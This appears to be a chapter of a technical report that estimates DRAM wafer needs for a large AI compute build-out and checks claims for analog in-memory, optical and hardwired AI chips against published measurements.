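The full example needs 17 million DRAM wafers a year if its chips have the same ratio of memory to arithmetic as Rubin. Older chips usually have more memory for their arithmetic. Epoch finds that Nvidia's 2026 chips have 2.7 times as much arithmetic per GB as Huawei's. The table therefore also shows the wafers needed at twice Rubin's ratio. The table assumes a very good 7 nm design, and its computing figures don't subtract communication losses, because idle processors need memory too.

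| Case | Rubin-equivalent GW | DRAM wafers a year, Rubin's ratio | Twice Rubin's ratio | New DRAM capacity by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one year, low | 2 | 0.3 million | 0.7 million | 3 million |
| After one year, high | 14 | 2.4 million | 4.8 million | 3 million |
| After three years, low | 8 | 1.4 million | 2.7 million | 13 million |
| After three years, high | 41 | 7 million | 14 million | 13 million |
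| Full example | 100 | 17 million | 34 million | 13 million |

The last column adds up the makers' expansion plans and assumes that 2029 brings as much new capacity as 2028.

The full example needs 17 million wafers, about 70% of what the four makers can process now, but other buyers are using that capacity. Patel says consumer devices account for more than half of memory demand, or at least 12 million wafers. AI buyers are already taking some of these by paying more. Patel expects smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027. Making HBM from wafers meant for phones would still require new stacking lines.

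Leading-edge chips will compete for the same memory. At Patel's ratio, the 200 gigawatts a year that EUV could support around 2030 would need 34 million DRAM wafers, nearly all of the 37 million that the four makers could process by the end of 2029. Nvidia can stretch the supply by using less memory per chip. Epoch reports that Nvidia is considering as little as 192 GB for Rubin Ultra, down from the 1,000 GB it first planned. But if HBM supply limits Rubin production, putting the same stacks on 7 nm chips instead adds no bandwidth and reduces total processing power. The older chips would add to the world's computing power only if they used memory that Nvidia doesn't want for Rubin, such as LPDDR or CXMT's HBM.

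## Judge a claim for analog computing

Analog in-memory computing would ease the memory shortage by doing arithmetic inside the memory that stores the model. Its developers also say it uses far less power than digital chips, and fabs can make the chips at 28 and 40 nm, where wafers are plentiful. If all this held at scale, it would be the best use for the older wafers in the running example, which add little computing power when made into digital chips.

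### How an array multiplies

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying a matrix of weights (the model's parameters) by a vector of inputs. An analog chip stores each weight in a memory cell as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through the cell. The cells form a grid, and the chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. The grid then does the multiplication in a single step, as *Memristor-Based Signal Processing for Compressed Sensing* explains. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is its conductance times the voltage. The currents that flow into a column's wire add up, by Kirchhoff's current law, so the wire's total current is the sum of those products.

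Take inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts, and conductances in microsiemens, so that the currents are in microamps:

- Column 1 has weights of 20 and 10, so its current is 20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.2 = 4.
- Column 2 has weights of 30 and −10. No cell has a negative conductance, so the chip subtracts the second cell's current: 30 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.2 = 1.

Suppose each cell is off by 10%. If column 1 has 22 and 9 instead of 20 and 10, the errors cancel and the current is still 4. If column 2 has 27 and −11, the result is 0.5, half the right answer.

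Errors of 10% are realistic. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a noise model fitted to one of IBM's analog chips, in which a weight half as large as the largest in its column is typically off by about 10% of its own value. Larger arrays don't necessarily reduce the relative error, because although many independent errors partly cancel, so do the positive and negative products that add up to the result.

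### Old nodes and costly converters

An analog array depends less on small transistors because it needs only a few memory cells per weight, while a digital multiplier needs many transistors. IBM's chips use phase-change memory, a material that conducts well when crystalline and badly when amorphous. It sits in the wiring above ordinary 14 nm transistors. Mythic, an American start-up, uses flash memory and made its first processor at 40 nm (Jadhav, 2020, *M1108 AI accelerator chip delivers up to 35 TOPS*).

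The analog circuits around the array also gain little from a newer node. They have to detect small differences in current or voltage, which gets harder as the supply voltage falls.

These circuits include the converters, which turn the chip's inputs into analog signals and its results back into numbers, because the rest of the computer is digital. A common way to convert a result is to turn it into a length of time and count clock ticks. Eight bits take up to 256 ticks, and each extra bit doubles that limit. A conversion therefore takes much more time and energy than a single analog multiplication.

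Large arrays reduce this overhead per multiplication, since one conversion can serve hundreds of multiplications. But a longer sum covers a wider range of values, so it needs a higher-resolution converter to preserve small differences. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes a chip with 256 converters in every core, one for each row of 256 weights.

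### Is the figure for the array or the system?

IBM's best-known analog result shows how much efficiency a chip can lose outside its arrays. Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, ran a speech model with 45 million weights on five 14 nm chips. The arrays alone could do 20 trillion operations a second per watt. The best of the five chips sustained 12.4 trillion, because moving data takes energy and some arrays were partly unused. The estimate for a full system, with the missing digital circuits added, was 6.9 trillion.

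That was 14 times better than the best result submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark, but digital chips have improved a lot since. Rubin's peak 4-bit speed works out to about 9 trillion operations a second per watt for the whole data centre.

| Hardware | Node | Trillion operations a second per watt | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM speech chips | 14 nm | 6.9 | Estimated full system |
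| IBM 64-core chip | 14 nm | 9.8 | Chip at top speed, 8-bit inputs and outputs |
| Mythic M1076 | 40 nm | 8.3 | One chip |
| Mythic M1076 | 40 nm | 5.3 | Card with 16 chips |
| Mythic's new design | – | 120 | Company claim |
| EnCharge | 16 nm | 150 | 8-bit multiplication and addition only |
| Rubin | 3 nm | 9 | Whole data centre, 4-bit peak |

The M1076 figures come from Vision Systems Design's *Mythic Expands Product Lineup with New Scalable, Power-Efficient Analog Matrix Processor*. The comparison favours Rubin in one respect, because digital chips fall far below their peak when they wait for memory.

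Mythic's newer claim is much bolder. Mythic (2025) announced 120 trillion operations per watt, 100 times better than the best GPUs, and up to 750 times more tokens per watt on trillion-parameter models, based on internal benchmarks. It also said one multiplication and addition takes 17 femtojoules, which works out to 118 trillion operations per watt if the pair counts as two operations. The headline figure therefore includes only the energy used for multiplications and additions. Mythic's web page *Changing the world, not the planet* nevertheless presents the 100-fold advantage as a system-level figure, though it also says the design is "designed to deliver" it.

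EnCharge, another American start-up, is clearer about what it measured. In *The 1000X Play for 2035?*, its chief technology officer, Gopalakrishnan (2025), labels the company's figure of 150 trillion as the efficiency of multiplication and addition alone. The company's first product, announced by EnCharge AI (2025), does more than 200 trillion operations a second and is meant for laptops and workstations, not data centres.

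### Does the model still work?

Noise is a bigger problem for language models than the speech result suggests. The speech chips got 9.5% of words wrong, compared with 7.5% for the same model in software. A language model bases each new word on the ones it has already produced, so one wrong word can cause more errors in the rest of the answer.

Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, retrained Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B to tolerate analog noise. The retrained models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. Ordinary models could not match that performance on analog hardware. Both retrained models are small, with at most a few billion parameters.

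A method that takes less compute leaves the noisy weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, with extra weights equal to about 0.5% of the total. One score rose from 38% to 71%, but there was still a gap of about 15% with the digital version.

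The most useful hardware test of 2026 also used models of this size. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a cluster of 16 flash-based chips made at 28 nm. The chips multiplied inputs by stored weights, and digital hardware did everything else. The table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

| Model | Digital | With analog chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.8% | 51.2% |
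| LLaDA-8B, 256 steps | 70.2% | 62.8% |
| LLaDA-8B, 512 steps | 74.1% | 71.2% |

LLaDA is a diffusion language model. It starts from masked text and fills it in over many steps, so it can leave uncertain words until it has more context, whereas Llama has to choose each word as it goes. More steps made LLaDA more accurate, but doubling them doubled the time and energy.

The hardware was still too noisy for either Llama or LLaDA. The chips' errors were about 15% of each weight, and Feng and colleagues estimate that Llama loses more than 2% of its performance when errors exceed 3%, and LLaDA when they exceed 9%.

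They also report that a LLaDA answer with 256 steps takes 1.6 joules, but this figure probably leaves out much of the work. If each step passes at least 256 words through 8 billion parameters, the answer takes about 10¹⁵ operations. Doing that with 1.6 joules would mean over 600 trillion operations per joule, five times even Mythic's claim.

A chip can also buy precision with repetition. At Peking University, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, solved equations of the form Ax = b on 40 nm chips whose cells have only eight levels:

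1. One analog circuit gives a rough answer, in one example accurate to only about 2.4 bits.
2. Other arrays calculate how far Ax still is from b. They split each number into small pieces, multiply the pieces separately and combine the results.
3. The first circuit uses the remaining error to correct the answer, and the cycle repeats.

For a 16 × 16 matrix, ten cycles gave 24-bit precision, comparable to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. But higher precision takes many operations. Even three cycles on a 4 × 4 matrix at 12 bits took 288 separate array multiplications.

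This result became known for the claim that it could reach 1,000 times the throughput of digital processors. That figure is a projection, and a news report republished by Peking University (2025) says it depends on "future improvements". It also applies to solving equations, which is useful for wireless networks and scientific computing. Running a language model involves no equation solving and uses much larger matrices at lower precision.

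Precision and speed figures may also come from different modes of the same chip. Le Gallo and colleagues ran all their accuracy experiments on a 64-core chip in a mode that splits each multiplication into four operations. The chip's top speed of 63 trillion operations a second probably comes from its faster, less precise mode.

### Are the weights fixed, and how long do they hold?

Writing to phase-change and flash cells is slow and wears them out, so chips that use them load the whole model in advance and leave it there. The stored values also drift. The error rate of IBM's speech chips rose from 9.5% to 9.9% after more than a week without recalibration. The increase is small, but a data centre would need the weights to hold for months, or would have to take chips out of service to rewrite them.

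Flash should last longer. Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026) describes the cell that Mythic will use in its next chips. The cell can store up to 8 bits, keeps its data for ten years and survives 100,000 writes, though it may not stay accurate to 8 bits for all ten years. A developer could install a new model every day without wearing out the cells. But the data from users' conversations changes constantly, and a cell rewritten once a minute would reach 100,000 writes in about ten weeks.

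Conversation data therefore has to stay in DRAM or SRAM. This limits how much analog chips can ease the memory shortage, because most of the data that processors read in Huawei's CloudMatrix test was conversation data.

EnCharge avoids fixed weights by adding up charge on metal capacitors, which vary less than memory cells. The chip can load new weights as it works, like a digital processor, and EnCharge says it matches the accuracy of 8-bit digital arithmetic. But the company optimised the design for computing rather than storage, so the weights still have to come from ordinary memory. The chip could therefore help with prefill, but it does little for text generation when memory bandwidth is scarce.

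### What does the digital remainder cost?

In attention, a language model compares each new token with the earlier ones. This comparison uses conversation data, so it usually runs on digital circuits. Attention layers also have fixed weights, which are unusually sensitive to noise. In simulations of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model, Chowdhury and colleagues found that putting only these weights, 3.9% of the model's parameters, on analog arrays did more damage than putting only expert weights that made up 81.5% of the parameters there.

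Keeping the sensitive parts digital saves accuracy but uses up most of the energy advantage.

| Share of parameters on a digital chip | Tokens per joule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.6 | 63.2% |
| 29% | 36 | 62.5% |
| 17% | 62 | 62.4% |
| 5% | 124 | 62.0% |
| None | 23,949 | 61.1% |

Moving just 5% of the parameters to a digital chip cuts the advantage from more than 2,000-fold to 12-fold. That would still be a very good result, but the comparison is with an A100-class chip serving 32 requests at a time. Digital chips become more efficient when they serve more requests at once, whereas the all-analog design's throughput doesn't improve.

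The digital chip uses nearly all the energy in the mixed designs, so its node still matters. Without EUV, manufacturers would have to make that chip on an older process too, which would lose part of the saving.

### How much silicon does a trillion parameters need?

An analog chip with fixed weights needs cells for every parameter, including those in experts that a given token doesn't use. IBM's 64-core chip measures 12 by 12 mm and holds 4,194,304 weights, so each weight takes up about 34 square micrometres. A trillion weights would need about 240,000 such chips.

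| Basis | Area per weight | Area for a trillion weights | 300 mm wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole IBM chip | 34 µm² | 34 m² | 490 |
| Its cores alone | 21 µm² | 21 m² | 300 |
| Two bare flash cells | 0.1 µm² | 0.1 m² | 1.4 |

The wafer counts ignore defects and losses at the edges. The last row assumes 0.05 µm² per cell, a typical size for flash built into 28 nm chips, and leaves out the converters and everything else around the array. A real flash design would need between 1.4 and several hundred wafers, so an estimate based on cell size alone could be far too low. For comparison, two Rubin packages have enough HBM for a trillion 4-bit parameters.

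Analog computing also seems to make worse use of a 14 nm wafer than digital computing does. At top speed, IBM's chip does only about 2% as much arithmetic per square millimetre as Rubin does in 4 bits, while the estimate for a good digital chip at 16 nm was 12%.

The case for analog is better at 28 nm, where digital chips would need 20 times Rubin's power. If a 28 nm analog chip matched the arithmetic density and efficiency of IBM's 14 nm chip, and defects and supporting chips took up the same share of silicon as they do for Rubin, each wafer would do 2% as much as a Rubin wafer. At 55,000 Rubin wafers per gigawatt, the 16 million older wafers in the highest three-year case would provide about 6 Rubin-equivalent gigawatts a year (16 million × 0.02 ÷ 55,000). Digital chips on the same wafers would provide 8 but draw 160 gigawatts, while the analog chips might draw only about 6, plus whatever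 the remaining digital work needs. Analog chips could therefore save a lot of power, but they would supply only a small part of the 100 gigawatts in the example.

### Why training is harder

A chip only needs to read a model's weights to run it, but training also requires changing them repeatedly. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) identifies three places where errors enter: the forward pass that produces an answer, the backward pass that works out how each weight should change, and the physical rewriting of the cells that store the weights.

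Rewriting is a particular problem because each change is tiny. A cell with 256 levels can't record a change of one part in 100,000 of its range, so the chip would have to add up about 400 such changes before moving the cell by one level. Li and colleagues accumulate small updates in this way, but a full training run would still need ordinary memory to store the running total for every weight.

Wear is another limit. A training run on 15 trillion tokens, in batches of 15 million, updates the weights a million times, which is ten times as many writes as Mythic's flash cells can withstand. Accumulating changes before writing them to the cells would reduce the number of writes, but nobody has trained a large language model from scratch this way. Li and colleagues leave the original weights fixed and train only a small set of additional ones. Gopalakrishnan lists analog training among the goals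 for the next ten years.

### What a scenario would need

Analog hardware is still far from the scale of a post-AGI build-out. The 2026 hardware test used a model with 8 billion parameters, about 1% of DeepSeek-R1's total, and ran only part of it on analog chips. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap by researchers from universities and companies including Nvidia, Google and IBM, treats analog accelerators as something to develop over the coming decade.

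Before a scenario counts on analog chips for running models, someone outside the companies would have to show:

- a complete model with hundreds of billions of parameters, matching a 4-bit digital version on long answers as well as short tests
- power measured for the whole system, including attention, conversation memory and converters, and compared with a current digital system serving as many users
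- accuracy that holds for months, with any time spent on recalibration counted
- an area per weight, with all the surrounding circuits, that lets a trillion parameters fit on tens of wafers and not hundreds
- a finished design in production at 28 or 40 nm, with a known yield

The last condition matters most for a three-year build-out, because even a finished design takes nearly a year to reach mass production. AGI might speed up the design work, but developers would still have to show that the chips keep their accuracy over time. A scenario that also includes training models on analog hardware would need a separate demonstration, starting with a large model trained from scratch.

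## Judge a claim for optical computing

An AI system can use light to carry data between chips or to do arithmetic. Companies already sell optical links in large numbers, but most optical processors are still prototypes. The two are easy to confuse because some companies have worked on both.

### Put the optics beside the chip

Electrical signals weaken as they travel, and faster signals weaken over shorter distances. In an ordinary network switch, data crosses the circuit board as an electrical signal before a pluggable transceiver at the edge turns it into light. By then the signal is so weak that the transceiver needs a processor to repair it. Co-packaged optics converts the signal to light inside the same package as the switch chip. According to Nvidia, this cuts the loss from 22 decibels to 4, a 63-fold improvement, and removes the need for the processor.

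Nvidia says that power falls from 25 W to 5 W per port. Each port carries 1.6 terabits a second, so the energy per bit falls about fivefold, from about 16 picojoules to 3. Other reported improvements are a little smaller. 许's *InP短缺将比内存更严峻* (2026) reports a 3.5-fold improvement for Nvidia's switches, and 许's *TrendForce：英伟达、博通CPO交换机展开小量出货* (2026) reports that Broadcom's Bailly switch uses up to 70% less power, an improvement of up to 3.3-fold.

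The effect on a whole data centre is modest. Nvidia (2025) put the optical network's power use at about 10% of the power used for computing, so a fivefold cut would save only about 8% of computing power.

The co-packaged products of 2026 mostly connect racks to each other. Nvidia's Spectrum-X Photonics switch entered full production in the summer, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers*. Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches* reports that the cloud company Lambda uses Nvidia's optical switches to connect more than 10,000 processors in Quebec. TrendForce expects sales to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028.

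Nvidia also plans optical links between processors that work as one machine. These links now use copper. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* that bandwidth per rack should rise from about 130 terabytes a second with Blackwell to more than 1,000 with Feynman, the generation planned for 2028. Nvidia's latest prototype puts the optics on a silicon interposer, closer to the computing chips.

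Moving optics closer to the chip makes repairs harder. *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* (Yi and Wilkerson, 2026) points out that technicians can quickly swap a pluggable transceiver, but a fault in co-packaged optics may mean replacing the whole package. Heat from the chip also disturbs the optics, and the package's yield is the product of its parts' yields. If a package had 32 optical engines and each had a 98% chance of working, all 32 would work in only 52% of packages. Nvidia therefore tests the engines before attaching them and keeps the lasers in separate modules that are easier to replace.

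Some companies prefer near-packaged optics, a compromise that puts the optics close to the chip but outside its package. Huawei plans to use near-packaged optics in its Ascend 960 supernode. James (2026), in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges*, reports that analysts expect these products to sell in volume until the end of the decade.

### What better links do for older chips

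At 3 picojoules per bit, sending a terabyte a second to another rack would take about 25 W, less than the 40 W that copper uses within a rack. This assumes that Nvidia's 5 W covers the whole conversion. Energy would then no longer be a reason to keep chips in one rack. Older chips would gain most because they have to spread the same model across more racks.

The main benefit is that processors spend less time waiting. In the running example, a good network raises system efficiency from 0.5 to 0.9 times Rubin's. But reaching 0.9 doesn't depend on co-packaged optics, since Huawei's CloudMatrix has a very good network with pluggable transceivers. Co-packaging should mainly make such networks cheaper to run and more reliable.

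Designers can also choose between a few fast lanes and many slower ones. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) favours arrays of small lasers for links between processors. It reports that faster lanes need extra signal processing and that their drivers are less efficient. Slower lanes use simpler electronics, so they should suit chipmakers without EUV.

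### Lasers are in short supply

Silicon can guide light but emits it very poorly, so silicon photonics relies on lasers made of indium phosphide. Most of the industry still makes these lasers on 2- to 4-inch wafers. Even a 4-inch wafer has about a ninth the area of a 300 mm wafer.

Two American companies, Lumentum and Coherent, have most of the world's capacity, and Nvidia invested $2 billion in each in 2026. In July, Lumentum's supply was about 30% below what customers wanted, according to *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (James, 2026). By October, it had sold out until early 2029, according to *Lumentum CEO：公司光学器件售罄至2029年，部分产品需求缺口达70%* (张). Its chief executive said new capacity takes three to five years to build. Existing plants can grow faster. Lumentum raised the capacity of its main Japanese plant 12-fold in two years.

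*China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain* (Yang, 2026) reports that China has restricted exports of indium phosphide since February 2025, causing shortages and raising prices. A Chinese build-out on older nodes would depend heavily on optical links, but it should be less exposed to these controls than American or Taiwanese companies are.

A rough count shows how many lasers the running example might need. In the high case after three years, the 41 Rubin-equivalent gigawatts would take about 42 million packages, each with a quarter of Rubin's arithmetic. Suppose each package has the link bandwidth of a Blackwell processor, 0.9 terabytes a second:

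- Nvidia's co-packaged optics use two lasers per 1.6 terabits a second, so each package needs nine.
- Counting both ends of the link between each package and its first switch, the total is about 750 million lasers.
- Pluggable transceivers use four times as many, or about 3 billion.

Lumentum's chief executive says that Nvidia and the large cloud companies already want hundreds of millions of lasers. Laser production would therefore have to expand greatly to meet the high case, even with the more economical design.

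Besides lasers, TrendForce lists optical engine yield, silicon photonics capacity and advanced packaging as constraints, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. AI processors compete for the same packaging lines.

### How light multiplies

The simplest optical multiplier is a modulator, which lets through an adjustable fraction of a light beam. If the beam's brightness represents an input and the fraction represents a weight, the light that comes out represents their product. A photodetector then adds the light from several modulators. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.8 with weights of 0.4 and 0.25 give 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Like conductance, brightness can't be negative, so the chip subtracts the results for negative weights.

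Other designs use interferometers, which split a beam in two, delay one half and recombine them. The delay determines whether the waves reinforce or cancel each other, and so how much light leaves through each exit. A mesh of interferometers can multiply by a whole matrix, but a computer must first calculate the delays. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can take about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12 × 12 matrix. That is fine for fixed weights but far too slow for attention, which multiplies two matrices that both change constantly. Newer designs use fast modulators to encode both matrices.

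As in an electrical analog array, *n* inputs and *n* outputs give *n*² multiplications for only about 2*n* conversions. Unlike electrical signals, light doesn't have to charge any wires on the way, and beams of different colours can share one path.

Optical parts are large because light can't be confined to much less than half its wavelength. For the infrared light used in telecoms, half a wavelength is about 0.2 micrometres in silicon. The channels that guide the light are usually about half a micrometre wide and must be spaced apart so that light doesn't leak between them. A complete multiplying unit is much larger. Each one in *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) takes up a little under 0.0064 mm², the area of a square 80 micrometres across. SMIC's N+3 process could fit about 700,000 transistors in that space.

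DUV machines can easily print the large optical parts, so fabs without EUV can make them, though the edges must be smooth to avoid scattering light. The electronics can also use older nodes. Lightelligence's processor has a 28 nm control chip, and Lightmatter's uses 12 nm.

Optical processors still need electronics for nonlinear steps, such as setting negative values to zero, because light beams normally pass through each other without interacting. MIT's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes a chip that performs these steps by diverting some of the light to photodiodes, which turn it into current.

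Light is also hard to store, so large models have to stay in ordinary memory. In the earlier DeepSeek-R1 example, reading parameters took nearly all the time, so even instant optical arithmetic would barely have sped up the model.

### What the processors have done

Lightmatter, an American company, has built the most capable optical processor for ordinary AI models. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi et al., *Nature*, April 2025) describes the processor, a package with four 128 × 128 optical arrays, about a million optical parts and 50 billion transistors. The processor ran the image model ResNet, the language model BERT and a system that plays Atari games. On one image test, it reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic without retraining.

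In the same issue, *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes Lightelligence's processor, PACE, which has a 64 × 64 array. Each cycle takes about 3 nanoseconds, according to *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026). PACE takes binary inputs, either light or dark, and repeats the multiplication until the answer settles. It solved certain optimisation problems 500 times faster than the best GPU systems, according to *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025). We can't infer much from this speed about language models, which need far larger matrices. Lightelligence released PACE in 2021, so it is older than the paper suggests.

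*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft machine built from separate parts instead of a photonic chip. Sixteen tiny LEDs shine through a liquid-crystal display that holds the weights. Photodetectors add up the light, and analog electronics apply the nonlinear step and send the result back to the LEDs. Each loop takes about 20 nanoseconds. The machine holds 256 weights at a time, can handle 4,096 by working in batches, and has classified small images and solved optimisation problems.

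LightGen, a chip from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is the best evidence that optical computing can beat electronics at an AI task. *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chip has millions of optical neurons and can generate and edit images. Its measured end-to-end speed and energy efficiency were both more than 100 times better than those of leading electronic chips. But generating images on a specialised optical chip is much easier than running a general language model on one, because a language model needs attention and hundreds of billions of weights.

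Zhou and colleagues built the largest system of 2026, using a chip with 256 × 256 multiplying units. They report 1,000 to 6,000 trillion operations a second at about 6 bits, and they tested the system with a model of half a billion parameters. The reported speeds are totals for 256 × 100 channels, but the system had only 64 transmitters, so the researchers probably tested the channels in groups and added up the results.

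### Compare Lightmatter with a GPU

Lightmatter's processor does 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 W of electrical power, or 0.84 trillion per joule. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, 2.5 times as many. The real gap is probably wider, because the B200's power figure includes its HBM and Lightmatter uses a simpler 16-bit format in which a block of numbers shares one scale factor.

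| Hardware | Trillion operations per joule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues' 9 × 3 array | 0.022 | Measured speed, estimated power |
| Lightmatter | 0.84 | Reported for the package, 16-bit block format |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.1 | 16-bit peak |
| Latest GPUs, according to Kalinin and colleagues | 4.5 | 8-bit peak |
| Zhou and colleagues | 330 | About 6 bits, assumes available packaging |
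| Microsoft | 500 | Projection for 100 million 8-bit weights |

The first row comes from *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026). Their chip is tiny, but they include the power used by the converters and amplifiers, which is most of the total.

Lightmatter's processor also does little arithmetic for its size. Its four arrays cover about 1,400 mm² and do 1.5% as many 16-bit operations per square millimetre as Rubin. For work that Rubin can do in 4 bits, the figure falls to about 0.2%, compared with the earlier estimate of 3% for a digital chip at 28 nm. Older wafers would therefore provide more arithmetic if they were used to make ordinary digital chips.

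### Why the projections are so high

Microsoft's figure is for a machine that doesn't exist yet. That machine would have 100 million weights, run at 2 GHz and do 400,000 trillion operations a second on 800 W. This is 16 million times the speed of the present machine, which does about 26 billion operations a second.

Even if Microsoft builds the machine, its advantage over GPUs could be smaller than the projected 110-fold. It runs a special type of model that repeats its calculation about nine times for each input, so an ordinary model of the same size needs only a ninth as many operations. That would reduce the advantage to about 12-fold, unless the repetition also makes the model better. Storing the weights is also a problem. Kalinin and colleagues expect 2 billion weights to take up to 1,000 modules, each about 4 cm across. At that rate, DeepSeek-R1 would need about 340,000 modules.

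Zhu and colleagues found that reported efficiencies for photonic chips differ by orders of magnitude, largely because some figures leave out lasers, converters or control circuits. *LightCode* (2025) reports that conversion and memory traffic often use ten times as much energy as the optical arithmetic.

The developers nevertheless have good reason to expect large gains, because larger arrays spread the energy used for conversion over more multiplications. The 9 × 3 chip does 2.25 multiplications per converted signal, while a 128 × 128 array does 64, so the larger array should be about 28 times as efficient. That would raise the smaller chip's 0.022 trillion operations per joule to about 0.6 trillion, close to Lightmatter's 0.84 trillion. Lightmatter's team thinks its design could grow to 512 × 512, which would increase efficiency by another factor of up to four.

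Lower precision could help even more, because

**converter power = constant × 2^bits × conversions per second**

Removing four bits cuts this power 16-fold, and many AI models now run in 4-bit arithmetic. With the larger array as well, Lightmatter's efficiency could in theory rise 64-fold, to about 54 trillion operations per joule, which would be well ahead of Rubin.

The two gains partly conflict. Adding up four times as many products can require one or two extra output bits, which makes the output converters use two to four times as much power. Lightmatter reduces this problem by amplifying small signals before conversion. Larger arrays also have more parts to keep stable, and neither change removes the need to read memory.

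Simulations that include these overheads are more encouraging than the hardware so far. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, one optical design used less energy per operation than a B200, but its computing density was competitive only with the much older A100's. Zhu had helped propose that design, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Lightmatter's priorities suggest that optical arithmetic isn't close to replacing GPUs. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* presents the company's optical processor as a look ahead and says today's problem is connecting millions of chips. The company's recent products are overwhelmingly optical links, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

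### What a scenario may assume

| Period | Optical links | Optical arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Pluggable optics across large supernodes, with co-packaged optics in some switches | None for large language models |
| 2028–2029 | Co-packaged switches in volume, and optical links between processors in the newest systems | Perhaps specialised work, such as optimisation or image generation |
| 2030 onwards | Widespread use, if laser production keeps up | Prefill and training, if a complete system beats current digital chips |

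For the three-year example, optical links can justify a system efficiency near 0.9 times Rubin's for most work if the scenario also includes enough lasers. Optical arithmetic should add nothing to the total. AGI could speed up the design of better optical processors, but companies would still have to develop a reliable manufacturing process, and the processors would compete with optical links for lasers and packaging.

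## Judge a claim for hardwired or probabilistic chips

Analog and optical processors are designed to make multiplication more efficient, while hardwired and probabilistic chips are designed to avoid much of the work an ordinary processor does. A hardwired chip runs a single AI model whose weights are built into its circuits, so it doesn't need to fetch them from memory. A probabilistic chip uses electrical noise to draw random samples, which an ordinary chip has to calculate.

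### How wires can hold a model

A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so many of a model's weights are the same. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, use this to save multiplications. Suppose an artificial neuron has inputs of 3, 5, 2 and 4, with weights of 2, 3, 2 and 3. An ordinary chip multiplies four times and adds up the results to get 37. In the hardwired design, the wires bring together inputs that share a weight:

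- The 3 and the 2 go to one region, which adds them and multiplies by 2 to get 10.
- The 5 and the 4 go to another, which adds them and multiplies by 3 to get 27.

The sum is still 37, but it took only two multiplications. In GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, a neuron with 2,880 inputs needs at most 16 multiplications. The wire routing encodes the weights, but each chip still has 320 MB of SRAM and some HBM for conversation data. Liu and colleagues laid out the circuits for a 5 nm process and simulated the full system, but they did not make a chip.

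Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has made a hardwired chip called the HC1, which runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, on a single 815 mm² die. The weights are in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the fab sets during manufacturing, and the conversation data is in SRAM. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), one transistor stores a 4-bit weight and does its multiplication, but Taalas keeps the circuit secret.

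TSMC makes the HC1 on its N6 process, so SMIC could probably make a similar chip on N+3 without EUV.

### Speed per user and total output

The HC1 generates 17,000 tokens a second for one user, according to Bajic in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. As Taalas's chief executive, Bajic has an interest in the claim, but the public can try the chip, and heise online measured almost 16,000 in its own test, reported in *AI inference cast in silicon*. On the same model, Nvidia's H200 generates about 230 and Cerebras's wafer-sized processor generates 1,936.

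The HC1 gains some of this speed by storing its weights in 3 and 6 bits, which lowers quality. Bajic acknowledges that the model does somewhat worse than on a GPU. Taalas's second generation, HC2, should use standard 4-bit numbers.

The 74-fold lead over the H200 is also a poor guide to total output, because a GPU serves many users at once. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra High Interactivity on Nvidia* describes one configuration in which raising the speed per user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

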